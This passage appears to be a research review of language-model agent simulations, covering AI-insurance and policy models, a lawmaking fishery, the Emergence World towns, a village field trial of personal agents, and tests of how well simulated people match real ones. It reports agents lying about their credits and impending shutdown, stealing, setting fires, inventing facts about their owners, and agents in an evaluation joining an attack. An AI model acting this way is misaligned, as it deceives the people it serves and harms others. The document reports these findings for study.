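*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes another hybrid simulation, in which a small language model, Qwen3-8B, decides whether each of 300 firms adopts AI and insures against its failures, while rules handle payments and claims. To estimate losses, the researchers had an AI agent perform 68,058 office tasks in isolated workspaces and converted its failures into costs. Over three random seeds, adoption averaged 84% with insurance and 75% without, and an average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt with insurance, compared with 4.3 without.

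The simulation held constant two classic problems of insurance that could reduce the benefit: insured customers may become careless, and the riskiest ones may buy the most cover. The program showed firms at most three of the four AI vendors at once, so the validity check confirming that firms never saw all four verified the code and not how realistic the firms were.

Simulations also vary in how much they leave to institutional agents. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026) connects one language-model policymaker to a conventional epidemic model. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) uses agents much more extensively, to play bodies such as a treasury and a parliament. A "Game Master" program resolves their actions, and a separate language model judges whether they behaved corruptly. Even in a small simulation, the rules for how agents interact can affect the results. In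 *Artificial Institutions* (2026), changing only a market's trading rules changed its prices, efficiency and division of gains.

Results also depend on which language model is used. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave seven models the AI race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had tested on people. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People's play also varied more than the models' did. It covered all 11 patterns the researchers identified, whereas all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two. In the benchmark simulation, one language model plays all six companies in a run, and companies played by Opus 4.6 spent a smaller share on safety than those played by Sonnet.

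Pham and colleagues also tested whether an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Hybrid designs avoid some of these errors because the program tracks the figures, though the agent still has to understand what they imply.

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could predict the effects of 153 real AI policies from 2024 onwards. The models predicted which of 34 kinds of stakeholder, such as chipmakers, each policy would affect and whether they would gain or lose. For all three models tested, one prompt covering every stakeholder worked better than a separate agent for each. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own barely helped. The test has limits, since the predictions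 were scored against answers that another language model had extracted from experts' analyses, and some of the models' training data may have included later events. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that adding agents improves a simulation's forecasts.

The researchers also tested why agents accept one another's proposals by replaying 121 cases in which an agent had taken up a partner's suggestion. Agents took the suggested action in 5.8% of cases without the proposal and in 35.5% with the partner's full argument. When the action was named as an option with no argument, they took it in 40.5%. The regulator in the benchmark simulation chooses from a list of six interventions in its prompt, so the list itself may affect its choices.

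## Societies of AI agents studied in their own right

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that societies of AI agents deserve study in their own right, not as imitations of human ones. An agent that chooses an action merely because it appears on a list is a poor stand-in for a regulator, but if the agent is a product that companies are about to deploy, the same habit is a finding about the product.

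When researchers study AI agents in their own right, the agents' behavior in the experiment should match how they would act in use, rather than how a person would act. The findings can also go out of date within months, when a company replaces the model.

Lee and colleagues call a group of agents a society only if the agents have objectives of their own, shared rules and the freedom to decide how to act. There must also be enough agents, interacting for long enough, to produce patterns that nobody could predict from one agent. Three agents that plan, write and review the same piece of software don't qualify, because they all serve one goal. Lee and colleagues think no existing system meets all these conditions, so the experiments below involve only partial versions of such a society.

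### A fishery with laws

GovSim, which Piatti and others introduced in 2024, tests whether language-model agents can share a resource such as a fishery without using it up. The resource collapsed in 43 of 45 combinations of model and scenario, according to a summary in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026).

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, kept the fishery and let the agents write its laws. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave in the lake doubles before the next round, up to the lake's capacity $C$:

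$$S_{t+1} = \min\left(C_{t+1},\ 2\,(S_t - \text{total catch}_t)\right)$$

Here $S_t$ is the stock of fish before round $t$, which is the most the agents can catch. A full lake of 100 units can therefore supply 50 per round indefinitely. Each agent needs 7 units per round, or 35 for all five, and an agent that runs out of both fish and savings drops out permanently. In a harsher version of the game, the capacity shrinks to 65, which supplies 32.5 per round. In the harshest, it shrinks to 56, which supplies 28, exactly enough for four agents.

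After fishing, agents can propose laws as short Python programs, which may limit catches, fine members, share out a common treasury or expel someone. Software tries each law on a copy of the game and shows the voters its effects. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round.

Rehm tested eight models with five runs each. When fish were plentiful, 75% of the communities that could make laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of those that could not. The difference is only suggestive, because the p-value is 0.21 after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. In the harsher versions, lawmaking made almost no difference, and nearly every community failed.

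Of all the laws the agents proposed, 16.9% had a preview that named an agent to be expelled. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35.4% of catch limits. Expulsion laws passed more often when they depended on a condition that had not yet come true, in which case the preview showed nobody leaving. To test whether this was the reason, Rehm had the models vote on different versions of one such law. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled and 55% when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. Showing voters the full program did not eliminate the difference, even though most of them correctly described the removal in their own words.

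In the fishery, the less visible version might have saved the community, but elsewhere it could be the harmful one. A company whose agents approve one another's code should check whether they are equally lenient about a harmful instruction that the test run does not trigger.

Two other changes each raised survival in the harshest version from 2.5% to 27.5%. When the models had more time to reason, the gain came entirely from communities that became smaller by expelling members. Starting with 100 units in the treasury helped mostly by way of sharing, and 10 of the 11 successful communities kept all five members. Rehm's main measure gives both results the same score because it counts starvation but not expulsion.

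In Project Sid, a 2024 experiment, the company Altera studied the division of labour by putting 30 agents in a village in the video game Minecraft and telling them all to survive and develop the village together. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that the agents took up about 15 occupations, including farmer, miner and guard, within 20-minute runs. When the researchers removed the component that inferred other agents' goals and intentions, the agents' work became more alike and individual agents kept switching tasks. The specialisation therefore depended on a component that Altera had built in, and agents without one might not specialise.

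### Five towns, four models

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran agents for much longer, 15 days. Their company, Emergence AI, built a simulated town with more than 40 locations, live news and New York's weather. The ten agents who lived there had over 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, publishing and voting. Like the agents in Park and colleagues' simulated town, they had a lasting memory and wrote reflections on it.

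Agents lost energy constantly and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. To earn them, agents presented their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also propose laws, new tools or the removal of a member, and a proposal passed with 70% approval.

The researchers set up five copies of the town with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In four of them, a different model ran all the agents in each town, and the fifth had agents run by all four models. The table gives crimes as a percentage of everything the agents did.

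| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crime rate | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | Moderate voting, with some dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | Proposals but no votes |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | The most votes, often divided |

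Every agent in the Grok town died within four days. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who examined the logs, think the cause was lack of energy. Violence seems a less likely explanation, because the Gemini town had a similar crime rate and all its agents survived. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own web page about the study, reports 183 crimes in the Grok town and 683 in the Gemini town over 15 days, or about 46 a day in each. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes but also died, because they did not do what they needed to do to survive.

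The crime counts are inconsistent. The web page gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the breakdown in the paper adds up to 237. The paper also puts the number of fires set by one agent, Flora, at 28 in one place and 56 in another.

A bigger problem is that few runs are available to examine. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each set-up "several times", without giving the number, and saw the same overall pattern each time, but they report only one representative run per town. Hyland-Wood and colleagues contradict them, writing that each set-up was run only once. The models were also cheap versions rather than each company's best, and Akkil and colleagues say their results are not a ranking.

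The instructions partly encouraged the crimes. They described violence and theft as illegal, but also listed punching among the ways to gain influence, which agents needed. The "conflict mediator" was supposed to "manufacture productive conflict", if necessary through physical confrontation. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". An office assistant will not receive instructions like these, so the crime rates are weak evidence of how often such an assistant would break rules at work. The differences between models are more informative, because all of them received the same instructions.

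Claude's town had no crime, but some of its agents lied to others, saying that they had no credits left and were about to shut down when the town's ledger showed that they still had some. A safety test that counted only crimes would have missed this. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages in Claude's town, compared with 7 in the mixed town, 4 in Grok's and 3 in Gemini's. These counts exaggerate the difference, because one lie sent to five agents counts as five and Grok's agents had only four days in which to lie.

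### The same model in mixed company

Companies usually test a model alone or with copies of itself. Akkil and colleagues found that models behaved differently among other models:

| Model | Crime rate among copies of itself | Crime rate in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

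Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and attribute it to the norms of the surrounding population. Grok's drop is large, but Grok ran only three of the ten characters in the mixed town, and the conflict mediator was not one of them. A fairer comparison would follow the same three characters in both towns.

The rise for Claude consists of three actions out of 8,168, all by one agent, Kade. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora and then stole credits from it twice. This shows that a model with a clean record among its own copies can break the rules when another agent attacks it. But it is a single episode, and it looks more like retaliation than adoption of the neighbours' norms. Kade never set fire to anything, and the other Claude agent committed no crimes.

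### Rebuilding the town

In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues tried to reproduce the Grok town. Emergence AI had published its prompts and logs but not the program that ran the town, so they wrote their own. Their version was smaller, with 39 tools and runs of two or three simulated days, and it used a newer Grok model because the original was no longer available.

In the first two trial runs, every agent died from lack of energy. The researchers added paid work so that agents could survive, and later a reward for crime, which they set high enough to produce at least ten crimes a day. Because they tuned the town until it resembled the original, its violence does not independently confirm the original result.

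The runs are more useful for showing how much results vary by chance. In three runs with no enforcement, the number of survivors ranged from two to seven and the number of crimes from 0 to 33. In a later study, five runs under identical rules had 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes, so a researcher who did only one run could have concluded that the society was violent or that it was peaceful. It is therefore hard to know how much of the contrast between Emergence AI's five towns would reappear if the runs were repeated, though the gap between Claude and Gemini is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference between the models.

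Hyland-Wood and colleagues also added punishment, which the original town lacked. In the study where agents could report a crime from anywhere, offenders typically committed another crime within one simulated hour of being punished. However, 54 of the 57 sanctions went to a single agent, Anchor, the conflict mediator, so this is weak evidence that AI agents in general ignore sanctions. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report against it as more conflict, which was what its instructions called for.

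The punishments may also have been too weak. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report of the crime was proven. Since agents reported only about a third of crimes, the expected loss was at most about 69 points, less than the gain. A test with heavier penalties and more than one habitual offender would better show whether sanctions can work.

Most of the crime continued despite punishment, while software that blocked forbidden actions before they took effect necessarily prevented all of them. All three researchers helped design that software, so they have an interest in this comparison. They limited the influence of that interest by registering their hypotheses in advance and publishing every run. However, they tested only one model, and a model that had been peaceful in Emergence AI's town might respond differently to punishment.

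Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, show how to test a claim about a whole society when runs vary widely. In their main experiment, they ran 12 separate worlds of six agents, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek, and treated each world as one observation, however many messages it contained. The agents lived on energy they earned by solving security puzzles, and they elected a leader. The leader assigned the puzzles in half the worlds, and a computer assigned them at random in the other half.

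Worlds where the elected leader could assign work became more unequal than worlds where the leader had only the title. The difference was 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines access to work with energy holdings. To see whether chance could explain it, Zhang and Shang considered all 400 ways of dividing the worlds into two equal groups within each model family, and only 2.5% gave a difference at least this large. Since the elections were the same in both kinds of world, the power to assign work must have caused the difference, not the title of leader.

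### Agents with real owners

The agents in these experiments act for themselves, but most commercial agents act on someone else's behalf. Magentic Marketplace, a 2025 simulation, had customer agents buy from business agents. According to a summary by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, it found that the business agents could manipulate the customer agents. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on Project Deal, a market with real goods in which Claude agents bought and sold for 69 employees over a week and closed 186 deals. People with stronger models got better results, and those with weaker models did not notice their disadvantage. A more controlled sequel, Project Swap, found that the choice of model affected the outcome more than the instructions did.

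Only a trial with real owners could reveal that participants did not notice. The finding suggests that customers may not complain about a poor agent, so a regulator could not rely on complaints to detect the problem.

A larger trial took place in June 2026 at Edge Esmeralda, a temporary community in Healdsburg, California. Edge Esmeralda (2026) had announced that it expected more than 500 people over four weeks, with about 150 there at a time. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes how participants used 239 personal agents to find events, answer practical questions and meet one another. To arrange introductions, the agents negotiated with other people's agents and passed on only the promising suggestions:

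| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible connections the system found | 9,688 |
| Suggestions it showed to people | 572 |
| Suggestions both people accepted by starting to chat | 147 |

For accepted connections, the agents negotiated for a median of 4.9 seconds, but a median of 20 hours passed between the discovery of a match and both people agreeing to it. Some participants already had more promising conversations than they could fit in, and arranging the meetings became a burden. An artificial society of agents alone would not reproduce this shortage of human attention.

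Some agents in the trial also invented personal details about the people they represented or credited them with ideas they had never had. Someone needs to be responsible for errors of this kind. In another part of the trial, agents distributed $10,000 of community money according to what they inferred their owners wanted. One owner said their agent had voted much as they would have, while another had to correct a vote. Nobody asked the owners to confirm the final allocation.

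One problem, familiar from GovSim, was that the agents used up a shared resource, in this case their credits for using the language models. Each agent was serving its owner, and nobody had given it a reason to leave any credits for the others.

Cosmos Institute, which helped organise the trial, calls it an initial field test. The trial had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 147 pairs would have met anyway at an event designed for meeting people. Researchers could simulate the same community with and without the agents, but they would have to guess which introductions people would accept.

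Observers of agents in public often cannot tell who is acting. Moltbook is a social network where large numbers of AI agents post, comment and vote. Lee and colleagues consider it valuable for watching agents interact at scale, but note that observers cannot tell from the public record whether an agent posted on its own initiative or because its owner told it to. Even at Edge Esmeralda, according to Huxiu, two apparently separate agents in a forum discussion were posting from the same account. In Emergence World, by contrast, the researchers had a record of every prompt and action, so they could trace Kade's thefts to the fires.

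Agents in real systems can also meet in ways that a simulation's designers may not think of, and that a simulated town with a fixed list of communication tools would not allow. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a 2026 security incident in which OpenAI agents being evaluated came into contact through a shared store of software packages. Most of the agents active there joined an attack. The evaluators had deliberately relaxed some safeguards, but they had not set up the store as a meeting place.

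For their next trial, the organisers in California want to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents whose decisions people must approve, and a mixture of the two. If they assigned these at random, they could measure how much time the approval step adds and how many of the agents' mistakes it catches.

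## How closely simulated people match real people

AI agents that stand in for people have to resemble them, unlike agents studied for their own behaviour. Researchers check the resemblance in three ways. An individual test compares each agent's answers with those of the person it represents. A population test compares the spread of answers among all the agents with the spread among the people, including how many hold rare views. An intervention test compares how much agents and people respond to a change, such as new platform rules.

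A simulation can pass one of these tests and fail another. The simulated delivery riders, for example, worked about as many hours as real ones, but that did not show how they would react to a new pay rule.

### Matching one person's answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes agents built to simulate 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers then gave the transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later. Their two sets of answers matched 79.5% of the time, so we shouldn't expect an agent to match a participant's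 answers much more often than that.

The 2024 version of the study became known for its 85% figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that agents matched participants 85% as well as participants matched themselves, compared with about 70% for agents that had only demographic facts. A November 2026 revision, using the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures. The last column divides each by 79.5%.

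| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Giving everyone the most common answer produces a relative score of 75%, so a score of 87% is only 12 points above that baseline. Demographic facts add almost nothing to the baseline. With the interview and survey together, the agents close about two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and the participants' own consistency.

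In five economic games with real money at stake, the extra information did not help. The agents predicted participants' choices no better than the average choice did, and they tended to choose whatever earned the most. Simulations of how people will respond to prices or fines could have the same problems.

Researchers often call agents modeled on specific real people digital twins. Toubia (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, released 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects, so that anyone could build twins from them. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the first twins were 71.7% accurate, about 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again.

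Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article, and registered their plans in advance. Twins built from more than 500 answers scored 74.8% for accuracy, compared with 74.6% for twins built from 14 demographic facts and 73.4% for the model with no personal information.

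The accuracy measure makes all three look better than they are. It is 100% minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a percentage of the scale's range. If five people answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale and all their twins answer 4, the average gap is 1.2 out of a possible 6. The twins score 80% even though they all give the same answer. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' measures how well the twins reflect differences between people. It averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic facts alone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise concludes that a low average error on personality questionnaires is not evidence that a model has captured an individual.

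Park and colleagues' revised study is more encouraging. It repeats one of Peng and colleagues' checks, which compares how often an agent agrees with the person it simulates and with a generic agent given no personal information. Agents given only demographic facts agreed with the generic agent 75% of the time and with their own person 61% of the time. Agents given interviews and survey answers agreed more often with their own person (73%) than with the generic agent (64%).

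The newer language model may account for some of the difference between the two studies, but the questions also differ. An interview about someone's life and politics reveals a lot about the attitudes measured in a general survey, and the transcripts even stated the answer to about one question in ten. It reveals less about how that person would respond in an unfamiliar experiment. Research on new technologies is more like the unfamiliar experiment, because people's reactions to a product they have never used may have little to do with anything they said in an interview. Peng and colleagues published their data, so other researchers could rerun the 19 studies with a current model to see how much of the problem remains.

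### The right average with too little variety

A simulation does not always need to match individuals. Forecasting how many people will leave a platform, for example, only requires the right mixture of people. But language models tend to act as what Wu, Peng and colleagues call an "average persona" (*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, 2026). Training rewards models for producing likely text, so they give too few unusual answers.

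An invented example in the style of the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models shows what can go wrong. Ten people use a platform, and each will leave once a certain number of the others have left:

| | Thresholds | Average | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | Everyone |
| Simulated users | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.5 | Nobody |

Among the real users, the person with a threshold of 0 leaves unprompted, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and so on until the platform is empty. The simulated users have the correct average threshold, but none has a threshold of 0, so nobody starts the exodus. They also misrepresent how the platform would respond to a shock. If three simulated users were gone, none of the rest would follow, but if four were gone, all of them would.

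Simulations built from real people's data have a milder form of this problem. In Park and colleagues' survey results, the standard deviation of the agents' answers was 70% of the human figure when the agents were given demographic facts, and 87% when they were given interviews and survey answers. The shortage is worse at the extremes. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 230 people in 10,000 are more than two standard deviations above the average. A simulation with 87% of the human spread would contain about 110 such agents, and one with 70% would contain about 20. A small minority may send most of the abuse on a platform or be the first to find a harmful use for a new tool, so a simulation that reproduces average behaviour could still miss the risk.

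The agents' opinions also matched their political ideology more closely than the participants' did. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 among agents with only demographic facts, and 0.38 among agents with the fullest information. Some of the echo chambers that persisted through all six design changes on Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform may therefore have formed because the agents were more consistently partisan than the people they represented.

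Simulated answers also varied less than real ones in a test where the model could not have memorised the results. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area from their answers to an earlier survey. They registered its predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them. The model predicted fairly well which questions would get high or low average answers, with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for two simple statistical methods. But the variance of its answers averaged 0.06, compared with 0.10 among residents. It also predicted that people would walk a few times a week, when the average answer was closer to a few times a month.

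A model can also predict the distribution of a group's answers directly, without simulating each member. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a specially trained model did this slightly more accurately than simpler methods for unseen questions from familiar surveys. Its error, the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted and actual distributions to match, was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for the national figure.

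Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies from 2023 to 2025 to find out how many checked whether simulated people vary as much as real people. Fourteen compared their results with human data. All 14 compared averages, but only nine compared variance, and seven of those nine found less variance among simulated people than among real ones. Nine of the 21 studies addressed questions where differences between people should matter a lot, such as how opinions spread through a network, and only four of these checked both the average and the variance.

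They advise researchers to report the variance rather than abandon the method, since some collective patterns need little variety. Schelling's model, for example, produces segregation even though all its agents follow the same rule. Where the variance is too low, they recommend claiming only that a broad pattern can occur, as most of the studies already did.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

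For anyone choosing a policy, the most important test of a simulation is whether it predicts the policy's effects. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They asked GPT-4 how such samples would respond to each version of the experimental material. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85. Adjusting for measurement error raised the correlation to 0.91, compared with 0.84 for predictions by members of the public.

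A high correlation means the predictions put the effects in roughly the right order, but it doesn't show that their sizes are right. Predictions of 10, 20 and 30 points for true effects of 1, 2 and 3 would have a correlation of 1. Language models tend to exaggerate effects. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran on both people and agents, the correlation was 0.92 for the best-informed agents, but the typical effect was 4.9 times too large. This is partly because the agents' answers varied too little, and the measure of effect size divides by the spread of answers. The sample a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so a researcher who relied on such a prediction would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the participants required.

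GPT-4 has been less reliable at reproducing interactions, where one factor's effect depends on another, such as when a message persuades only one group. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78% of published field experiments, but did worse on studies of gender and of places outside the West. Some of its correct answers may have come from published results in its training data.

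Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested AI models on results that appeared only after the models' training data ended, so the results could not have been in that data. Vivalt gave the models the plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and had them forecast the effects. On 862 results from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

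Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, got much worse results when they used models to simulate the participants. They used two trials of ways to increase COVID-19 vaccination, one in Ghana and one in Sweden, with official records of who got vaccinated. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points in the part of the sample set aside for testing. Four models trained on related trials and surveys gave estimates of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

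The researchers also trained the models on a pilot sample, a fifth of each trial's participants. This brought the simulated vaccination rates close to the real ones, so the models now did well on a population test. But they had mostly reproduced the pilot data. The payment appeared to add 1.6 points in the pilot, and the models trained only on the pilot predicted 1.6 to 2.8. Across both trials, the models' errors were no easier to distinguish from chance than the errors of a forecast that no intervention would work. Untrained GPT-4o estimated the payment's effect at 4.2 points, but the results were public before its training, so its training data may have included them.

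Vivalt used much stronger models than Batistoni and colleagues, who used GPT-4o and fairly small open models. Vivalt also asked the models for an outside forecast, while Batistoni and colleagues had them simulate one person at a time. Vivalt averaged over many trials, so the result is weak evidence of whether a forecast for any particular trial will be right. Researchers could test which difference matters by using both methods with the same current model on the same unpublished trials. Even if outside forecasts turn out to be the better method, they would not be enough for artificial societies, because a forecast of an average effect does not supply agents who can argue, imitate one another or leave a platform.

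### Why believable agents are weak evidence

Many simulations of interacting agents have not undergone any of these tests. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 papers in which language-model agents represent people and affect one another. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, and seven more used them as their only main form of validation. In a subjective check, the researchers, paid workers or another language model judge whether the agents seem human, or the researchers argue that the results resemble a familiar social pattern.

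People are poor at recognising AI-written text, so they can easily judge simulated behaviour to be realistic, especially if they never see it side by side with real behaviour. Ratings from a language model are no better evidence of realism. When researchers measured the text instead, they found that the agents wrote longer and more polite text than people do.

Larooij and Törnberg's deeper objection is that a model should be valid for its purpose, and believability is often irrelevant to that. A simulation used to test a new way of ranking posts has to accurately reproduce when users react to one another and how the feed responds. It could get all of that wrong and still produce posts that pass for real tweets. The workers who ranked the agents in the simulated town by believability, for example, were judging interview answers, which are little evidence of how gossip would spread in a real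 town.

The review concludes that language models may make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse. Modellers have traditionally justified a model either by fitting it carefully to data or by keeping it so simple, as Schelling did, that anyone can see why it produces its result. Language-model agents are hard to fit to data and too complicated for anyone to see why they produce the results they do.

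### Which disagreements the evidence can settle

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that five problems with these simulations are tractable: too little diversity, bias in how models portray particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers that come from processes unlike human thought, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. They are optimistic because most studies have tried only a few of the available remedies, which include using interviews instead of demographic labels, training on human data, asking the model to predict as an expert, and registering predictions in advance.

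They argue that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where raising interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. This is reasonable when a study of real people follows, as with Bafna and colleagues' ranking of survey questions, because a false lead then does little harm. The argument is weaker when the aim is to discover what could go wrong with a technology. Simulations whose agents vary too little will tend to miss harms that start with unusual people, and no later study will correct the mistake if nobody thinks to look for those harms.

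In the latest tests, the remedies reduced the distortions but did not eliminate them. Using interviews and survey answers closed about half of the gap between demographic agents and people on most of the distortions that Park and colleagues measured. An open model trained on other participants' answers closed a median of 69% of the gap. Neither approach made choices in economic games more realistic.

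Better models alone may not solve the problem. Vivalt's forecasts improved with newer models, but Park and colleagues found that, when given only demographic facts, the older GPT-4o had much less of a problem with low variety than Claude Opus 5.5. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a benchmark on which post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, made models less like people across several model families. A model may therefore become worse at impersonating people even as it gets better at predicting them.

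More data will not settle every dispute. A company that wants a forecast might accept a simulation that predicts collective behaviour well even if nobody can say why its agents acted as they did, but a sociologist who wants an explanation could still reject it.

Most of these tests question agents one at a time, so the largest gap in the evidence is about how agents interact. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o agents discuss foreign-policy decisions in groups, either as equals or as advisers to a leader. In five of six comparisons, changing the scenario shifted the agents' decisions in the same direction as those of human groups. However, the human results had been public since 2022, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training. Zhu and colleagues also cite an experiment with a reasoning task in which simulated groups settled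 on an answer sooner than human groups, perhaps because their members differed too little at the start.

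## Whether results survive changes in the simulation's design

A simulation can match every individual's behaviour and still get the effect of a policy backwards. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Bias Cascade* with two people, A and B, who each choose 0 or 1 in two rounds and want to end on the same number. Both choose at random in the first round, and A always repeats that choice in the second. If B can't see A's choice, B also repeats their own, and the pair match half the time. Suppose a policy reveals A's first choice to B, and that a human B copies it while a simulated B picks the opposite. The policy then raises the success rate from 50% to 100% among humans but cuts it to zero in the simulation. Data on individual choices wouldn't show this difference, because each person, human or simulated, still chooses 1 half the time in every round, with or without the policy.

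The proof shows only that this can happen. Zheng and colleagues also tested language models on 30 tasks based on classic human studies. The best model scored 0.847 for getting the direction of an effect right when it predicted the effect, and 0.453 when it played the participants.

Researchers can never design a simulation entirely from data, so they have to make some choices themselves, such as who acts first, how long a run lasts and how to lay out a prompt. Many of these choices would not appear on any list of parameters, so varying numerical parameters, as the CovidSim study did, tests only part of a conclusion's robustness.

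### Rebuilding rule-based models

*Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) tested whether Sugarscape could reproduce the results of a simpler model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In Axelrod's model, villages on a grid have five cultural features, such as dress or religion, each with 15 variants. At each step, a random village meets a random neighbour. The more features they share, the more likely the village is to copy one of the neighbour's features that differs from its own. The run stops when every pair of neighbours shares either all five features or none.

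The researchers fixed Sugarscape's agents in place and gave them Axelrod's copying rule. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those of Axelrod's model in 11 of 12 comparisons, but on the largest grid Axelrod's model ended with an average of 16.25 cultural regions and Sugarscape with 9.23. The cause was a difference in how the two programs chose which agent acted next, which the team had noticed but thought too small to remove. Sugarscape went through a shuffled list, so every agent acted once per cycle, while Axelrod's program drew an agent at random each time, so some acted twice before others had acted at all. When Sugarscape also drew agents at random each time, its average rose to 14.8, and the gap was no longer statistically significant.

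Whether the first version counts as a failure depends on what it is claimed to reproduce. Axtell and colleagues distinguish identical numbers, statistically indistinguishable distributions, and "relational equivalence", where two models merely show the same pattern. Even the mismatched first version reproduced Axelrod's most surprising finding, that a large grid ends with fewer regions than a medium one. Axtell and colleagues also warned that models can look equivalent when a test uses few runs, because such a test rarely detects a difference.

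Rebuilding a model can also reveal that its author stopped it too early. In a 1986 model by Axelrod, each time one of the 20 agents cheats, it gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. An agent that sees the cheating can punish it, which takes 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. Because punishers lose points too, the norm against cheating tends to collapse. Axelrod then let agents also punish anyone who saw cheating and did not punish it. With this change, the norm took hold in all five runs of 100 generations.

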